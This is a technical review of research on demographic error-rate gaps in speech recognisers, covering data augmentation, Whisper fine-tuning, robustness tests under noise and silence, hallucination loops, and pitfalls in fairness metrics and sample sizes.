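Voice-changing methods have had a better test in Dutch, where group gaps are large. *Using Data Augmentations and VTLN to Reduce Bias* trained a recogniser on about 430 hours of speech from native adults and tested it on other groups. These are the WERs for read speech:

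| Speakers | No change | Speed perturbation | Speed perturbation and SpecAugment | Both, plus VTLN | Gap to native adults, before and after all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native adults | 9.6% | 7.0% | 7.0% | 7.2% | |
| Native children, 6–13 | 42.9% | 36.7% | 36.1% | 32.6% | 33.3 to 25.4 points |
| Native teenagers | 22.1% | 20.5% | 18.8% | 17.8% | 12.5 to 10.6 points |
| Native speakers over 65 | 28.1% | 27.2% | 26.0% | 23.7% | 18.5 to 16.5 points |
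| Non-native teenagers | 54.0% | 55.6% | 51.1% | 49.8% | 44.4 to 42.6 points |
| Non-native adults | 59.0% | 61.2% | 58.8% | 55.4% | 49.4 to 48.2 points |

Averaged over this speech and recordings of the same groups talking to a machine, WER fell from 45.9% to 39.0%, and the average gap to native adults fell from 29.1 to 25.2 points. Children account for much of the reduction, which makes sense if these methods mainly imitate or cancel differences in anatomy. Speed perturbation alone cut children's errors by six points but slightly increased non-native speakers' errors. The Delft researchers suggest that it skewed the training data further towards native speech, although that data already contained only native speakers.

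The results are less favourable when measured by the max/min ratio. Non-native adults' error rate in read speech went from 6.1 to 7.7 times that of native adults, and the ratio also rose for the other four groups, though only marginally for children.

The reference group, native adults, was tested on recordings from the same corpus as the training data. The other groups' recordings came from a second corpus, so part of each gap is due to corpus shift. All the groups improved, but within the second corpus the gap between the worst-served group, non-native adults, and the best-served, native teenagers, grew from 36.9 to 37.6 points in read speech and from 20.5 to 25.7 points in speech to a machine.

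The same group reached a similar conclusion in a follow-up, *How to Evaluate Automatic Speech Recognition* (Patel, Hutiri and colleagues, 2025), which trained nearly identical systems without VTLN. Speed perturbation and SpecAugment together cut the average WER from 44.6% to 39.3%. The gap, calculated in four ways for each of two speaking styles, clearly fell in one of the eight cases, barely changed in three and rose in four. The follow-up's unaugmented system differed from the earlier one by 1.8 points on non-native adults' read speech, so the 1.2-point narrowing for that group in the table may be meaningless.

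Starting from a larger model did not avoid the problem. When Patel and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper-small on the same native adult speech, WER on read speech fell from 17.1% to 7.8% for native adults but rose from 58.1% to 60.8% for non-native adults.

### Simulating women's voices

Fucci and colleagues trained on 504 hours of TED talks, about 70% of it spoken by men, and altered recordings to sound like the other gender. They moved the pitch to around 250 Hz and raised the resonances by 20% to imitate a woman, or moved the pitch to around 140 Hz and lowered the resonances by 20% to imitate a man. One version altered half the clips and picked the target gender at random, changing only the pitch when the target matched the speaker's own gender. This raised the share of female-sounding speech from about 30% to 40%.

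On the larger test set, this version cut women's WER from 8.5% to 7.7%, the 9.87% relative improvement reported in the abstract. Men's WER fell from 10.8% to 10.5%. But women already had the lower error rate on this test set, so the gender gap widened from 2.3 to 2.8 points. Evidently, a group with less training data doesn't always get worse results. Fucci and colleagues suspect that accents explain the gap, because the men's accents ranged from Northern European to Kenyan, while most of the non-American women were native English speakers.

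On a second test set of 12 mostly American speakers, the baseline WER was higher for women (8.7%) than for men (6.6%), as expected. Ordinary VTLP, which doesn't target either gender, raised these to 9.0% and 7.6%. The gap narrowed from 2.1 to 1.4 points because WER rose more for men than for women.

### Four ways to fine-tune Whisper

A method that narrows a gap on one corpus may not do so on another. ElGhazaly, Mirheidari and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness in Automatic Speech Recognition Isn’t a One-Size-Fits-All*, checked this by fine-tuning Whisper-small on 80% of Fair-Speech and testing it on unseen speakers from Fair-Speech and three other corpora. They compared plain fine-tuning with three alternatives:

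- equal numbers of clips from men and women
- extra copies of the clips, converted to a voice of the other gender
- a contrastive objective, which uses those copies to train the network to represent a sentence the same way in either voice.

The contrastive loss for a clip *a* and its converted copy *b* is

loss = −log [exp(sim(*a*, *b*) / 0.1) / Σ exp(sim(*a*, *k*) / 0.1)]

where sim measures how similar two internal representations are, and the sum covers the copy and three clips with different words. If the similarity is 0.8 with the copy and 0.5 with each of the others, the loss is 0.14. If all four similarities are 0.5, it rises to 1.39. ElGhazaly and colleagues gave this loss a weight of either 5% or 20% and the ordinary transcription loss the rest.

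The table gives WER for women, then men. EdAcc contains video calls between people with a variety of English accents, and CognoSpeak contains clinical interviews, many with people who have cognitive impairment or dementia.

| Fine-tuning | Learning rate | Fair-Speech | LibriSpeech audiobooks | EdAcc | CognoSpeak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7.1%, 15.2% | 7.3%, 7.9% | 29.1%, 31.3% | 20.1%, 21.1% |
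| Plain | 10⁻⁵ | 5.2%, 8.4% | 12.6%, 13.1% | 39.1%, 40.8% | 43.6%, 42.2% |
| Contrastive, 5% | 10⁻⁵ | 5.2%, 9.3% | 11.2%, 12.4% | 36.8%, 37.7% | 46.3%, 43.1% |
| Gender-balanced | 10⁻⁷ | 5.7%, 10.1% | 8.0%, 8.8% | 26.3%, 29.1% | 16.6%, 17.5% |
| Gender-swapped copies | 10⁻⁷ | 5.5%, 9.9% | 8.4%, 9.3% | 26.8%, 29.5% | 17.6%, 18.7% |
| Contrastive, 20% | 10⁻⁷ | 5.6%, 10.1% | 8.2%, 9.0% | 26.3%, 29.1% | 19.3%, 20.8% |

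Plain fine-tuning narrowed the gap on Fair-Speech the most, from 8.2 to 3.2 points, but doubled the error rate on the clinical interviews. ElGhazaly and colleagues conclude that the fairest method on the corpus used for fine-tuning can be the worst on other corpora, and that gender balancing carries over more reliably.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the network, is another possible explanation. It was tuned separately for each method and ended up 100 times higher for plain fine-tuning and the 5% contrastive version than for the other three. The two models with the high rate did badly on every new corpus, while the three with the low rate did about equally well despite using different methods. Balancing alone could hardly have changed much, because women had already supplied 54% of the training clips. Testing plain fine-tuning at the low rate would show whether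 any of the three low-rate methods improves on it, but the published results don't include that test.

The narrower gender gap did not carry over to new corpora, even with the three gentler versions. They lowered errors for both genders on EdAcc and CognoSpeak, but the EdAcc gap widened from 2.2 points to 2.7 or 2.8. On CognoSpeak, the gap stayed near one point for two of them and grew to 1.5 for the third. On LibriSpeech, errors rose for both genders and the gap widened slightly.

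Chance could also account for some of the differences between methods. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) fine-tuned another speech model on 460 hours of audiobooks six times, changing only the random seed, which determines things like the order of the training clips. Between runs, WER varied by 0.04 points on held-out audiobook speech, but by 8.57 points on Common Voice and 4.68 points for Black speakers in Fair-Speech. A seed that gives good results on audiobooks can therefore produce a model whose accuracy is much less equal across speaker groups. More varied training speech reduced this effect but did not remove it.

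For gender on Fair-Speech, Ginjala and colleagues calculate that the max/min ratios of two single runs must differ by more than 0.53 to exceed the variation between seeds. The ratios of the five fine-tuned Whisper models range only from 1.61 to 1.82. The threshold is a rough guide because it comes from a different model and different training data, but these results give little reason to rank the five methods. The improvement for men is more convincing because all five models cut men's WER by at least five points.

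### Finding the poorly served speakers first

Balancing by gender assumes that gender is what makes a voice hard to recognise. Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition*, instead searched recordings from Amazon's voice assistant for groups, or cohorts, with poor results. One search used US ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents belonged to the same census category. The other sorted speakers into 50 clusters using speaker embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a network computes so that similar voices get similar lists. The researchers then took the 10% of clusters in which the recogniser was least confident.

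WER was 42% higher for the ZIP-code cohort than for everyone else, and 65% higher for the voice-based cohort. The voice-based cohort was also larger, with 10% of the population compared with 0.8%. Dheram and colleagues picked both cohorts because recognition was poor for them, so the figures compare two ways of finding difficult speech and don't measure how unequal the service is overall.

They tried two remedies, on the ZIP-code cohort only. The first added more of the cohort's recordings to the training data, with transcripts from a stronger recogniser. The second gave the recogniser an extra input indicating whether the speaker belonged to the cohort.

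| Training | Cohort's share of training data | Cohort's WER above everyone else's | Change in cohort's WER | Change in everyone else's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8% | 56.3% | | |
| More cohort recordings | 9.0% | 46.2% | −5.0% | +1.6% |
| Cohort membership as input | 0.8% | 38.5% | −10.0% | +1.6% |
| Both | 9.0% | 40.0% | −9.0% | +1.6% |

The gap narrowed mostly because recognition of the cohort improved, though recognition of everyone else got slightly worse. Surprisingly, combining the remedies did not help further. Dheram and colleagues attribute this to the labels. They trained a classifier to recognise the cohort by sound, and it assigned only 40% of the added recordings to the cohort. A recogniser that treats everyone in a ZIP code as having the same kind of speech will often make the wrong adjustment.

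Errors in the reference transcripts may also account for part of the gap. Two human transcribers disagreed on 37% of recordings from the ZIP-code cohort and 28% of those from other speakers. If a transcriber mishears a word that the recogniser gets right, it still counts as an error in the WER, and no training method can remove it.

Meta's *Improving fairness and robustness in speech recognition* (2023) describes a method that needs no demographic labels. The software cuts the training speech into ten-second pieces, clusters similar pieces and gives the recogniser each piece's cluster number as an input. It sometimes replaces that number with "unknown" during training, and always uses "unknown" when people use the system. Meta reports a 10% relative improvement overall and gains for every speaker group. The largest gains were for accents and, among age groups, for people aged 66–85. Meta's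 announcement gives no error rates by group, so it's unclear whether the gaps narrowed in percentage points.

Meta also found that location and self-reported ethnicity were poor indicators of accent, which fits Amazon's experience with ZIP codes. Such labels are still needed to check who gets worse service, but clusters of similar voices might be better for choosing which recordings to add. Amazon did not test this, as it tried neither remedy on the voice-based cohort, where the gap was larger.

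## Tests of trained recognisers on degraded speech from different groups

Few researchers have measured how noise training affects different speaker groups, perhaps because each comparison requires retraining a recogniser. Testing already trained recognisers on degraded recordings takes much less computation. These tests show which groups lose the most accuracy on a noisy street or a bad connection, but not whether different training would have prevented the loss.

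Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine public models this way on about 43,000 recordings from Fair-Speech and Common Voice. They degraded the recordings in four ways, at three strengths each:

- background noise at 20, 10 or 0 dB
- room echo that takes 0.3, 0.6 or 1 second to die away
- a stretch of silence, lasting 25%, 50% or 75% of the clip's length, inserted at a random point
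- masking, which blanks out 10%, 20% or 30% of the clip in several pieces.

With nine models, 12 conditions and two datasets, this came to 216 runs.

### Nine models on clean speech

One of the models, wav2vec 2.0, outputs characters directly, without a language model. The three Whisper models produce text piece by piece, each depending on the previous ones, so they also learn from their training transcripts which words tend to follow each other. The other five pass the sound to a large language model (LLM) that had already been trained on written text. Ginjala and colleagues wanted to know whether an LLM, which has learned mostly standard written English, makes recognition less equal across groups.

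These tests used models that had already been trained, so their results can't separate the effect of noise in the training data from everything else that differs between developers. They also can't measure the gap between seen and unseen speakers, because the training speakers of most of the models are unknown. wav2vec 2.0 is an exception, since its labelled training speech came from a known set of audiobook readers. Whisper's training data was 680,000 hours or more, and Qwen Team's *Qwen3-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes about 40 million hours with machine-made transcripts.

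These are the WERs on clean Fair-Speech recordings:

| Model | Everyone | Black speakers | Best-served ethnic group | Group gap | Max/min ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| wav2vec 2.0 | 32.2% | 41.6% | 26.3% | 15.3 points | 1.58 |
| Whisper-small | 11.5% | 18.6% | 4.6% | 14.0 points | 4.04 |
| Whisper-medium | 8.8% | 12.4% | 3.8% | 8.6 points | 3.28 |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 7.8% | 10.2% | 3.3% | 7.0 points | 3.13 |
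| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 5.9% | 11.0% | 3.0% | 8.0 points | 3.68 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 4.7% | 8.5% | 2.8% | 5.7 points | 3.03 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 6.6% | 11.7% | 3.4% | 8.3 points | 3.47 |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 5.3% | 8.1 points | 2.53 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 8.0% | 12.1% | 5.3% | 6.8 points | 2.28 |

Black speakers had the highest error rate with all nine models. By either measure, error rates were no more unequal across groups for the models with an LLM than for the Whisper models, so these results don't support the worry about written English.

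The two measures rank the models differently, though. By ratio, wav2vec 2.0 is the most equal model, even though it gets 41.6% of Black speakers' words wrong and has the widest gap in percentage points. Ginjala and colleagues call this "low-accuracy parity". Among the more accurate models, they recommend Granite-Speech-8B for ethnic fairness because of its ratio of 2.28. But Qwen3-ASR-1.7B has a lower error rate than Granite for all seven ethnic groups and a smaller gap in percentage points, so it's hard to see who would benefit from choosing Granite.

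Some of the Whisper figures may be unreliable. For White speakers in the Fair-Speech dataset, Ginjala and colleagues report a WER of 10.5% with Whisper-small, whereas Veliche and colleagues report 4.5% with the same model. Added words can't explain the difference, because they account for less than one percentage point of the 10.5%. Whisper may have missed words in long recordings, since it processes 30 seconds at a time and some Fair-Speech recordings last about a minute. Until the difference is explained, the similar WERs for Black and White speakers with Whisper-large-v3 (10.2% and 9.4%) are also doubtful.

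Speakers in Fair-Speech answered in their own words, so some of any gap between groups could come from what they said. Ginjala and colleagues mistakenly describe it as a set in which everyone reads the same sentences, and conclude that any gap must come from the sound or the model.

### Why ratios shrink as errors rise

To compare gaps before and after degradation, Ginjala and colleagues divide one max/min ratio by the other:

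α = max/min ratio on degraded speech / max/min ratio on clean speech

They call α the amplification ratio. A value above 1 means the degradation has widened the relative gap between the groups, and a value below 1 means it has narrowed it.

With 30% of the audio masked, α for ethnicity was between 0.36 and 0.79 for all nine models. This doesn't mean that masking helped anyone. Suppose masking removes 30% of everyone's words and leaves the rest as easy to recognise as before. A group's error rate then becomes

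new WER = 30% + 0.7 × clean WER

For Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, Black speakers' WER would rise from 8.5% to 35.9% and White speakers' from 2.8% to 32.0%. The ratio would fall from 3.03 to 1.12, an α of 0.37, because both groups would have lost 30% of their words. The formula predicts an overall WER of 33.3%, and Ginjala and colleagues measured 33.9%.

A max/min ratio is never below 1, so α cannot fall below 1 divided by the clean ratio. This limit is 0.63 for wav2vec 2.0 and 0.25 for Whisper-small. Whisper-small's α could therefore be lower just because its groups were less equal on clean speech.

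Noise at 0 dB also lowered most models' ethnicity ratios, with α between 0.59 and 0.97. The better models were still fairly accurate at this noise level; Qwen3-ASR-1.7B's overall WER on Fair-Speech rose only from 4.7% to 7.4%. The ratio can fall at any level of accuracy because it depends on proportional changes. If noise added 2.7 percentage points to every group's WER, this model's ratio would fall from 3.0 to 2.0, while the gap in percentage points would stay the same.

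The gap in points can widen even when the ratio falls. If the ratio drops from 3.0 to 2.4 (α = 0.8), the gap grows if the best-served group's error rate rises by more than 43%. At 0 dB, the overall error rates of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Whisper-large-v3 rose by about 55%. Ginjala and colleagues tabulate group error rates for only two degraded runs, both for accents, so readers can't tell from α alone whether noise widened or narrowed the ethnic gaps in points.

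Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models*, degraded the model instead of the sound by storing each of Whisper-base's weights in only four bits. On Common Voice, WER rose from 9.6% to 12.3% for Canadian accents and from 24.9% to 27.8% for African accents. The gap between the two groups grew slightly, from 15.3 to 15.5 points, but the ratio of their error rates fell from 2.6 to 2.3.

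Some ethnicity ratios did not fall. Granite-Speech-8B had an α of 1.12 at 0 dB, and four models had an α between 1.09 and 1.13 with the longest echo. These changes are small, and some could be due to chance.

### Noise and accents

Accent gaps on Common Voice widened more clearly. Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had the lowest accent ratio of the nine models on clean speech, at 1.82, but its ratio rose to 2.96 with noise at 10 dB (α = 1.63).

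| Accent | Clips | WER, clean | WER, 10 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% |
| England | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| United States | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% |

The rise in error rate for Indian accents, from 7.8% to 11.3%, is the most convincing result because it is based on 511 clips. The size of α depends on far fewer, since both ratios divide the error rate for the 51 African-accented clips by the rate for one of the two other small groups. Canadian speakers' error rate fell when noise was added, presumably by chance, since the drop amounts to about seven words. If it had stayed at 4.6%, the noisy ratio would have been 2.6.

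Comparing only the two largest groups gives a more stable figure. Indian-accented speakers had 1.35 times the US speakers' error rate on clean recordings and 1.53 times at 10 dB, which gives an α of about 1.13. The gap nearly doubled, from 2.0 to 3.9 percentage points. Noise seems to reduce this model's accuracy more for Indian-accented speakers, and the change in percentage points shows this better than an α of 1.63.

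One possible reason is that the recogniser has a larger margin for error with familiar accents. If a US speaker's "t" is clear enough on a quiet recording, noise can hide part of it without changing the output. Words spoken in an accent that is less common in the training data may already be close to being mistaken for other words, so the same noise causes more errors. Ginjala and colleagues did not test this explanation.

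### Invented words after a silence

Inserting silence produced the most extreme α, although it hides none of the speech. With 25% silence inserted, Whisper-small's accent ratio on Common Voice rose from 3.23 to 15.0, an α of 4.64. The error rate for African accents rose to 4.2 times its original level, about 85%, while the rate for Canadian speakers hardly changed.

Whisper sometimes outputs words when nobody is speaking, which researchers call hallucination. These words often resemble video subtitles, which were part of its training data. In *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio*, Barański, Jasiński and colleagues (2025) gave Whisper-large-v3 more than 300,000 recordings without speech, and it produced text for 40.3% of them. About a quarter of these outputs were "thank you" and a tenth were "thanks for watching". Whisper can also get stuck repeating a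 phrase. Each piece of output depends on the previous ones, so a phrase that has appeared twice is more likely to appear again.

If Whisper gets stuck in a loop, repeating itself, it can add hundreds of wrong words to the transcript of one short clip, which can greatly raise the error rate for a group of only 51 clips. At around ten words per clip, the African-accented group has about 500 words in total, so a rise in the error rate from 20% to 85% is about 330 extra errors. Ginjala and colleagues let Whisper produce up to 440 word pieces per clip, so one or two looping transcripts could account for the entire increase.

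Two other findings fit this reading. First, α dropped back to about 1.1 at 50% and 75% silence, which would be odd if silence reliably confused Whisper-small on African accents. Ginjala and colleagues suggest that mild silence crosses some threshold that longer silence does not, but a rare accident would produce the same pattern. Second, short silences rarely cause hallucinations. Barański and colleagues added non-speech sounds before or after clips that Whisper-large-v3 had transcribed correctly. They detected hallucinations in 0.3% of results with one second of added sound, 11.9% with ten seconds and 44.5% with 30 seconds. In a ten-second clip, 25% silence is only 2.5 seconds.

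Such results can be unstable. The larger Whisper-large-v3 had a WER of 19.0% for Indian accents on clean speech, compared with 17.6% for Whisper-small. Ginjala and colleagues take this as a sign that the larger model hallucinates on Indian accents in particular, but the 95% confidence interval for its WER runs from 9.5% to 43.5%. The model inserted 495 extra words into its transcripts of these 511 clips, and 213 of them were repetitions from loops. Without those 213 words, its WER would be about 14.9%, lower than Whisper-small's.

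With 75% silence, Whisper-large-v3's error rate for Indian accents fell to 14.5%, while its error rate for speakers from England rose from 7.7% to 30.4%. Added words accounted for nearly all of that rise. Ginjala and colleagues describe this as a redistribution of bias between groups, but it may instead reflect a few repetition loops that happened to occur in different clips. Running each condition several times, with the silence in different places, would show which groups' speech triggers loops more often.

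There is still good reason to expect hallucination to harm some groups more than others. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites an earlier finding that about 1% of Whisper transcripts contain invented content, and that this happens more often in recordings with long pauses. People who pause more, for instance because of a speech disorder, would then get more invented words even if they pronounced their words the same way as other speakers.

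This problem can sometimes be fixed without retraining. Barański and colleagues used a separate program to find the stretches with speech and passed only those to Whisper. The share of test files with hallucinations fell from 21.3% to 0.2%, and WER fell from 104.8% to 8.0%. They had chosen files that provoke hallucinations, so ordinary recordings would gain much less. Qwen3-ASR was trained to output a "no speech" label, which may be why silence barely affected it.

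### Does audio compression explain accent gaps?

A recogniser with an LLM has to condense the sound into a short sequence of vectors that the LLM can process. Ginjala and colleagues label this compression low for Qwen3-ASR, medium for Canary-Qwen and high for Granite-Speech, which uses a module called a Q-former. They conclude that compression predicts accent gaps better than the size of the LLM does, and that the design of the audio encoder is the main way to improve fairness. They suspect that heavy compression removes fine details of pronunciation.

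The evidence for this is the ratio across all six accents. The last column of the table uses only the Indian and US groups, which have far more clips than most of the others.

| Model | Compression label | Max/min ratio, six accents | Indian WER divided by US WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | Low | 2.72 | 1.47 |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | Low | 1.82 | 1.35 |
| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | Medium | 2.00 | 1.23 |
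| Granite-Speech-2B | High | 3.30 | 1.24 |
| Granite-Speech-8B | High | 3.74 | 1.21 |

The pattern disappears, and may even reverse, with the two large groups. Granite's high ratios come mostly from very low error rates on about 100 Canadian clips and, for the 8B model, a high error rate on the 51 African clips. Even in the six-accent column, the smaller Qwen3-ASR model does worse than Canary-Qwen despite having lower compression. The two Qwen3-ASR models differ mainly in size.

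The comparison also covers only three designs, which would fall in the predicted order by chance one time in six. Each has its own encoder, LLM and training data. Qwen3-ASR's encoder was trained on about 40 million hours of audio, while *Granite-speech* (2025) describes training on public corpora. Qwen Team credits a final round of training, on about 50,000 clips, with much of the model's resistance to noise. Any of these differences could affect accuracy on accented speech as much as compression does.

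The compression labels are rough. Qwen3-ASR's encoder shortens its input eightfold, to one vector for every 80 milliseconds of sound, so the signal is not really uncompressed. Ginjala and colleagues acknowledge training data as a confound, and their later study tested mainly Whisper models because model families differ in architecture, training data and encoder all at once. A proper test would train one model several times on the same speech and change only how many vectors per second reach the LLM.

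Compression does correlate with the number of loops. With 30% masking on Fair-Speech, repetitions made up 3% of the words added by Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, 30% of those added by Canary-Qwen and 49–57% of those added by the Granite models. This pattern is based on thousands of added words rather than a few dozen clips, but it comes from the same three designs.

Some of the test sentences may also have been in the LLMs' training data, since many Common Voice sentences come from Wikipedia. Memorised text could help most when masking has removed the sound, because the model could fill in the missing part, though Ginjala and colleagues argue that it can't help there. The error rates suggest that models rarely filled in missing words this way. With 30% masking on Common Voice, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 35.7%, and the formula for losing 30% of the words predicts 35.4%.

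### Gender and language in Speech Robust Bench

Shah, Solans and colleagues (2024), in *Speech Robust Bench*, applied a much wider range of damage. Their 114 test conditions include noise, echo, changes of pitch and speed, and adversarial attacks, which are small alterations computed to make a recogniser fail. For gender, they report

log WER ratio = log (women's WER / men's WER)

which is positive when women have the higher error rate and negative when men do. Unlike the max/min ratio, it keeps track of which group is worse off.

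On average, the models did worse for women on English and Spanish audiobooks, but worse for men on TED talks, Common Voice and recorded meetings. Every dataset had the same kinds of degradation, so that can't explain why the gap reversed. More likely, the men and women in each collection differ in other ways, such as accent, microphone or topic. A gender gap found in one collection, as in the TED talk experiments by Fucci and colleagues, is weak evidence about men and women in general.

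The log ratio also doesn't measure how much the degradation changed the gap. If a model gets 6% of women's words and 5% of men's wrong on clean speech, then 12% and 10% in noise, the log ratio is 0.18 both times, even though the error rate rose by six points for women and five for men. To show that a model is less robust for women, Shah and colleagues would need to subtract the clean value, as they do elsewhere in the benchmark when they report the rise in WER.

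One test compared English with Spanish in four multilingual models. Whisper-large-v2 had a lower WER on clean Spanish (5.8%) than on clean English (8.0%), but environmental noise raised its errors about four times as much in Spanish, on a scale that adjusts for how badly each condition damages the sound. The English and Spanish scores are not fully comparable, because the English score averages audiobooks and TED talks while the Spanish one comes from audiobooks alone.

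### Enough speakers, and comparable ones

Contradictions like these led Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) to ask, in *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, how much of a reported gap comes from the test set. They recommend computing an error rate for each speaker and then averaging over speakers, because clips from one person aren't independent and people who recorded more would otherwise count for more.

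Ginjala and colleagues calculated their confidence intervals by resampling clips, which makes the intervals too narrow. Fair-Speech has about 45 clips per person. If the errors in two clips from the same person have a correlation of just 0.1, the correct intervals are √(1 + 44 × 0.1), or about 2.3, times as wide. At that width, the intervals for Black and White speakers would still be well apart with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B but would overlap with Whisper-medium.

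Herron and colleagues also work out how many speakers each group needs:

n = 2 × (z₁ + z₂)² × σ² / δ²

δ is the gap to detect, σ is how much error rates vary between speakers, and z₁ and z₂ set the acceptable risks of a false alarm and of a missed gap. With the usual z values of 1.96 and 0.84, a σ of 15 points and a δ of 10, each group needs about 35 people. Detecting a gap of 5.7 points, like that of Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, would take about 110 people per group with the same σ. More clips per person help only a little, because they don't reduce the differences between people.

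Fair-Speech has 180 Black and 124 White speakers, but two of its seven ethnic groups have fewer than 35. Ginjala and colleagues accept any group with at least 50 clips, which two speakers can supply. This makes it hard to interpret their most extreme ratio, in which Whisper-small's error rate is 15 times as high for native speakers of French as for native speakers of Filipino. However, tests of degradation use clean and degraded clips from the same people, so a researcher can calculate each person's loss of accuracy, which removes many of the differences between people.

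Groups of speakers can also differ in traits other than the one being studied. Herron and colleagues tested three recognisers on Fair-Speech and first found the usual gaps. Men had far higher error rates than women, and people aged 31–45 did worse than the other age groups. They doubted the age result because voices change little in middle age. When they compared only speakers who matched on all the other recorded traits, the overall age and gender differences were no longer statistically significant. Black speakers still had higher error rates and White speakers lower ones. The matched groups are small, so the comparison could have missed a modest gender gap, but most of the original gender gap probably reflected the different ethnic makeup of the male and female groups.

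Recording quality is another possible confound. In their study of compressed Whisper models, Ginjala and colleagues estimated the SNR of each Fair-Speech clip and adjusted for it. After the adjustment, the ethnic gap remained in all 34 combinations of model and precision, and the ratio was 15% larger on average. Their SNR estimate doesn't capture echo or distortion.

Noise already in a recording also affects how hard a noise test is. If a clip already has an SNR of 15 dB, adding noise at 20 dB lowers it to about 13.8 dB, while a clip that starts at 30 dB ends up at 19.6 dB. A group with noisier phones would therefore face a harder test at the same nominal SNR. At 0 dB, the added noise is so much louder than the existing noise that these differences almost disappear.

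The choice of measure can matter as much as any of this. Veliche and colleagues' larger video-trained model had a WER of 4.9% for Black speakers and 4.0% for White speakers, a ratio of 1.2. When they fitted a regression that gives each speaker a separate baseline, the ratio was about 2. Most of this difference is probably because the regression describes a typical member of each group, while the plain WER gives extra weight to a few people with very many errors.

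Dividing by a small gap can distort a comparison, as it did with Baranger and Maison's R score. *InterBias-SV* (2026) tested systems that check whether a voice belongs to a particular person. The average gender gap was wider in all nine noisy conditions than on clean speech, but dividing each system's noisy gap by its clean gap gave values from −158 to 194. The gaps themselves are also hard to compare, because each gender had 5,000 clean trials and only 555 noisy ones, and smaller samples produce larger gaps by chance.

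Herron and colleagues also suggest removing outliers, and they dropped speakers and clips more than three standard deviations from the mean. This keeps one unusual person from determining a group's result. It would probably also remove most of Whisper-small's 4.64, since a transcript with hundreds of repeated words is an outlier of this kind. That may be right for comparing accents, but the speaker still has an unusable transcript, so repetition loops need to be counted separately for each group.

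## A factorial experiment on hand-designed features and gender gaps

Tests of finished recognisers can't show how much the input features contribute to a group gap, because the models differ in so many other ways. Hutiri, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Tiny, Always-on and Fragile*, trained 17,280 small command recognisers, covering every combination of the features and other settings, and scored each network separately on men and women. This seems to be the largest experiment of its kind. Ordinary feature choices changed the gender gap, but much less than the choice of dataset did, and not always in the same direction.

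### Every combination of settings

Each network receives a clip of one word and picks one of 35 possible words. For each dataset, the researchers trained one network with every combination of these settings:

- a sample rate of 8 or 16 kHz
- 20, 26, 32, 40, 60 or 80 mel bands
- the mel spectrogram itself, or 10, 11, 12, 13 or 14 MFCCs computed from it
- time frames of 20, 25, 30 or 40 milliseconds
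- a step between frames of 40%, 50% or 60% of the frame length
- one of two window functions, which fade out the edges of each frame
- a network with two convolutional layers, or a cheaper "low-latency" one with a single convolutional layer.

That makes 3,456 networks per dataset. The MFCCs come from the logarithms of the band energies:

c_k = Σ log(E_j) × cos(πk(j − ½) / J)

where E_j is the energy in band *j* and *J* is the number of bands. Coefficients with a large *k* describe fine ripples in the spectrum, so keeping only the first dozen or so discards them.

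One dataset was Google Speech Commands. The other four contained English, German, French and Kinyarwanda words from the *Multilingual Spoken Words Corpus*, which Mazumder, Chitlangia and colleagues made by cutting Common Voice sentences into single words. For those four, Hutiri and colleagues used the gender that volunteers had stated. Google Speech Commands has no such labels, so they paid online workers to listen to every clip and label it male or female. A man with a high voice could therefore be labelled female in that dataset. Every training batch had equal numbers of clips from men and women.

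### A ratio of accuracies

The researchers measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which is 1 for a perfect recogniser and about 0 for guessing. With 35 similarly common words, it is close to the ordinary share of correct answers. They call their measure of the gap *reliability bias*:

reliability bias = Σ |ln(group's accuracy / overall accuracy)|

Suppose overall accuracy is 0.80, with 0.84 for men and 0.76 for women. The bias is |ln 1.05| + |ln 0.95| = 0.049 + 0.051 = 0.10. When overall accuracy lies between the two groups' accuracies, as it does here, it cancels out of the sum, and the bias equals ln(0.84 / 0.76). A bias of 0.10 therefore means that accuracy is about 10% higher for the better-served group, whether that group is men or women.

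Reliability bias can be small even when the max/min ratio of error rates is large. If accuracy is 98% for men and 96% for women, the bias is only 0.02, although the error rate is twice as high for women. As a recogniser gets worse, the ratio of error rates tends to shrink, but reliability bias tends to grow. A four-point gap in accuracy gives a bias of 0.05 when accuracy is around 0.80 and 0.13 when it is around 0.30.

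This affects the results of a follow-up experiment in which Hutiri and colleagues shrank some of the networks by setting most of their weights to zero. With 90% of the weights removed and the lowest learning rate, the median MCC fell by more than 0.5 and the median bias rose by 0.18. Some of the rise in bias would have occurred even if the gap in points had stayed the same.

### Men ahead in three datasets, women in one

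The larger network was more accurate than the low-latency one on every dataset, and 16 kHz was better than 8 kHz. The results for bias were less consistent. The last column of the table is for low-latency networks at 8 kHz.

| Dataset | Clips | Higher accuracy for | Median bias at 8 kHz, compared with 16 kHz | Input with the lower median bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Speech Commands | 104,541 | Varies | Higher | Mel spectrogram |
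| English | 200,628 | Men | Higher | Mel spectrogram |
| German | 85,572 | Men | Higher | MFCCs |
| French | 75,644 | Men | Higher | MFCCs |
| Kinyarwanda | 53,608 | Women | Lower | Mel spectrogram |

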